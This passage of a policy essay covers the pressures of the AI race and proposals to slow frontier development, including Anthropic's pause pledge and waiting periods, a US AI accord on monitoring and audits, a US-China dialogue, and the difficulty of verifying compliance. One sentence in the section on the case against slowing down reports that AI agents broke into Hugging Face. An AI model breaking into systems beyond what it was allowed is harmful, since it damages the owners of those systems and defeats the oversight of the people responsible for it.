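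Anthropic also made pausing depend on having a lead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy previously included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

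This condition is sound because if a careful developer stops while an equally advanced but less careful one continues, the careful one gives up its influence and the world may be no safer. But when two developers are level, neither has a significant lead. If both follow this rule, neither pauses, even if each would have paused had the other done so. The 2013 model suggests that developers are also most tempted to cut precautions when the race is close. A conditional pledge works better if the developer promises to pause when its rivals do.

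### What people have tried since July

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but doesn't commit its signatories or their employers to slowing anything.

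In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that spending more on preventing risks was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators inside the company and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise sets a limit on the pace of development.

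A second essay followed on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model and testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During the wait, it won't use that model for research to make the next generation more capable, but its safety and security researchers can use the model once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

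The waiting period suits iterative alignment unusually well because generation N can help with safety before it helps build generation N+1. Like any minimum generation time, it would also rule out singular growth, but would still allow up to 26 generations a year.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability, and to let the responsible agency extend it. A 60-day wait would allow at most six such gains a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. He also proposes compulsory audits and official powers to stop the training or internal use of a model that lacks adequate safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he considers voluntary measures by individual companies insufficient. He is right if developers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. As of early December, the 90-day wait was still a proposal.

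In September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the whole process. These commitments are not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method.

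On 3 December, officials met the companies and agreed on a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

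These controls could make each company's checks more thorough, but a company could meet all four commitments and still train new models as fast as before. The commitments also cover only some competitors. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the September meeting without signing. Conitzer lists several start-ups pursuing AI-driven self-improvement, including Recursive and Mirendil, and none is among the six signatories.

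The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected it to meet by November. Before travelling to China for Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. None of these aims limits what either country may build. Regular contact could still reduce enmity, and a warning channel might give each side some of the confidence in the other that cooperation in a Stag Hunt requires.

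### The case against slowing down

Some opponents reject the premise that AI development has become too fast, and Trump continues to support rapid development. If the danger is small, as in Conitzer's game with a risk of 1/4, everyone gains by going ahead, and delay harms people. Amodei knows this harm personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen have even less reason to accept a delay. But better checks are needed even without an intelligence explosion, since AI agents broke into Hugging Face without one.

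Another objection is that a slowdown would help less careful or less democratic rivals. Amodei himself opposes a full stop, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models and copy methods that have already proved efficient. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too.

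Limits on computing power might also set the leaders back less than one would expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a developer that gives up half its computing power falls back by less than a third of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Withholding finished models from release would probably preserve the lead, but it wouldn't slow capability growth inside the companies.

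Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a lead of this size is far too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that slowing down for that long requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

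ChinaTalk and Lifland could both be right. A lead of six or seven months allows a slowdown of a few months, but not one of several years. The choice between acting alone and seeking a treaty therefore depends largely on how long alignment will take, which nobody knows.

A treaty also requires each side to know whether the other is complying. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China can watch each other's progress well enough. He was examining a plan for each country to sabotage any rival project that came too close to superintelligence, but much of his argument also applies to treaties. Inspectors can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are easier to hide. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that had needed far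 less money and equipment than its American counterparts. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for inspectors to follow, and it happens in many laboratories at once. A country that spies on its rival to check compliance can also appear to be stealing the rival's methods.

Even a voluntary delay inside one country is hard to confirm. The Tech Trenches post points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, and nobody outside will see when training begins. The post accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, since Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Evaluators with employee-level access could check both the delay and the wait.

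Pachocki's proposal of a shared limit based on perplexity would give outsiders a number to check. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that he has not named a first threshold and that rival companies would need to trust each other's figures, probably through an outside audit. Publishing the figures before an agreement could do harm, because it would bring the race closer to the case in the 2013 model where every team knows how far along the others are, which is usually more dangerous than ignorance. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Developers could reduce the danger by first reporting their figures in confidence to an auditor, who would tell the others only whether each company had stayed below the limit.
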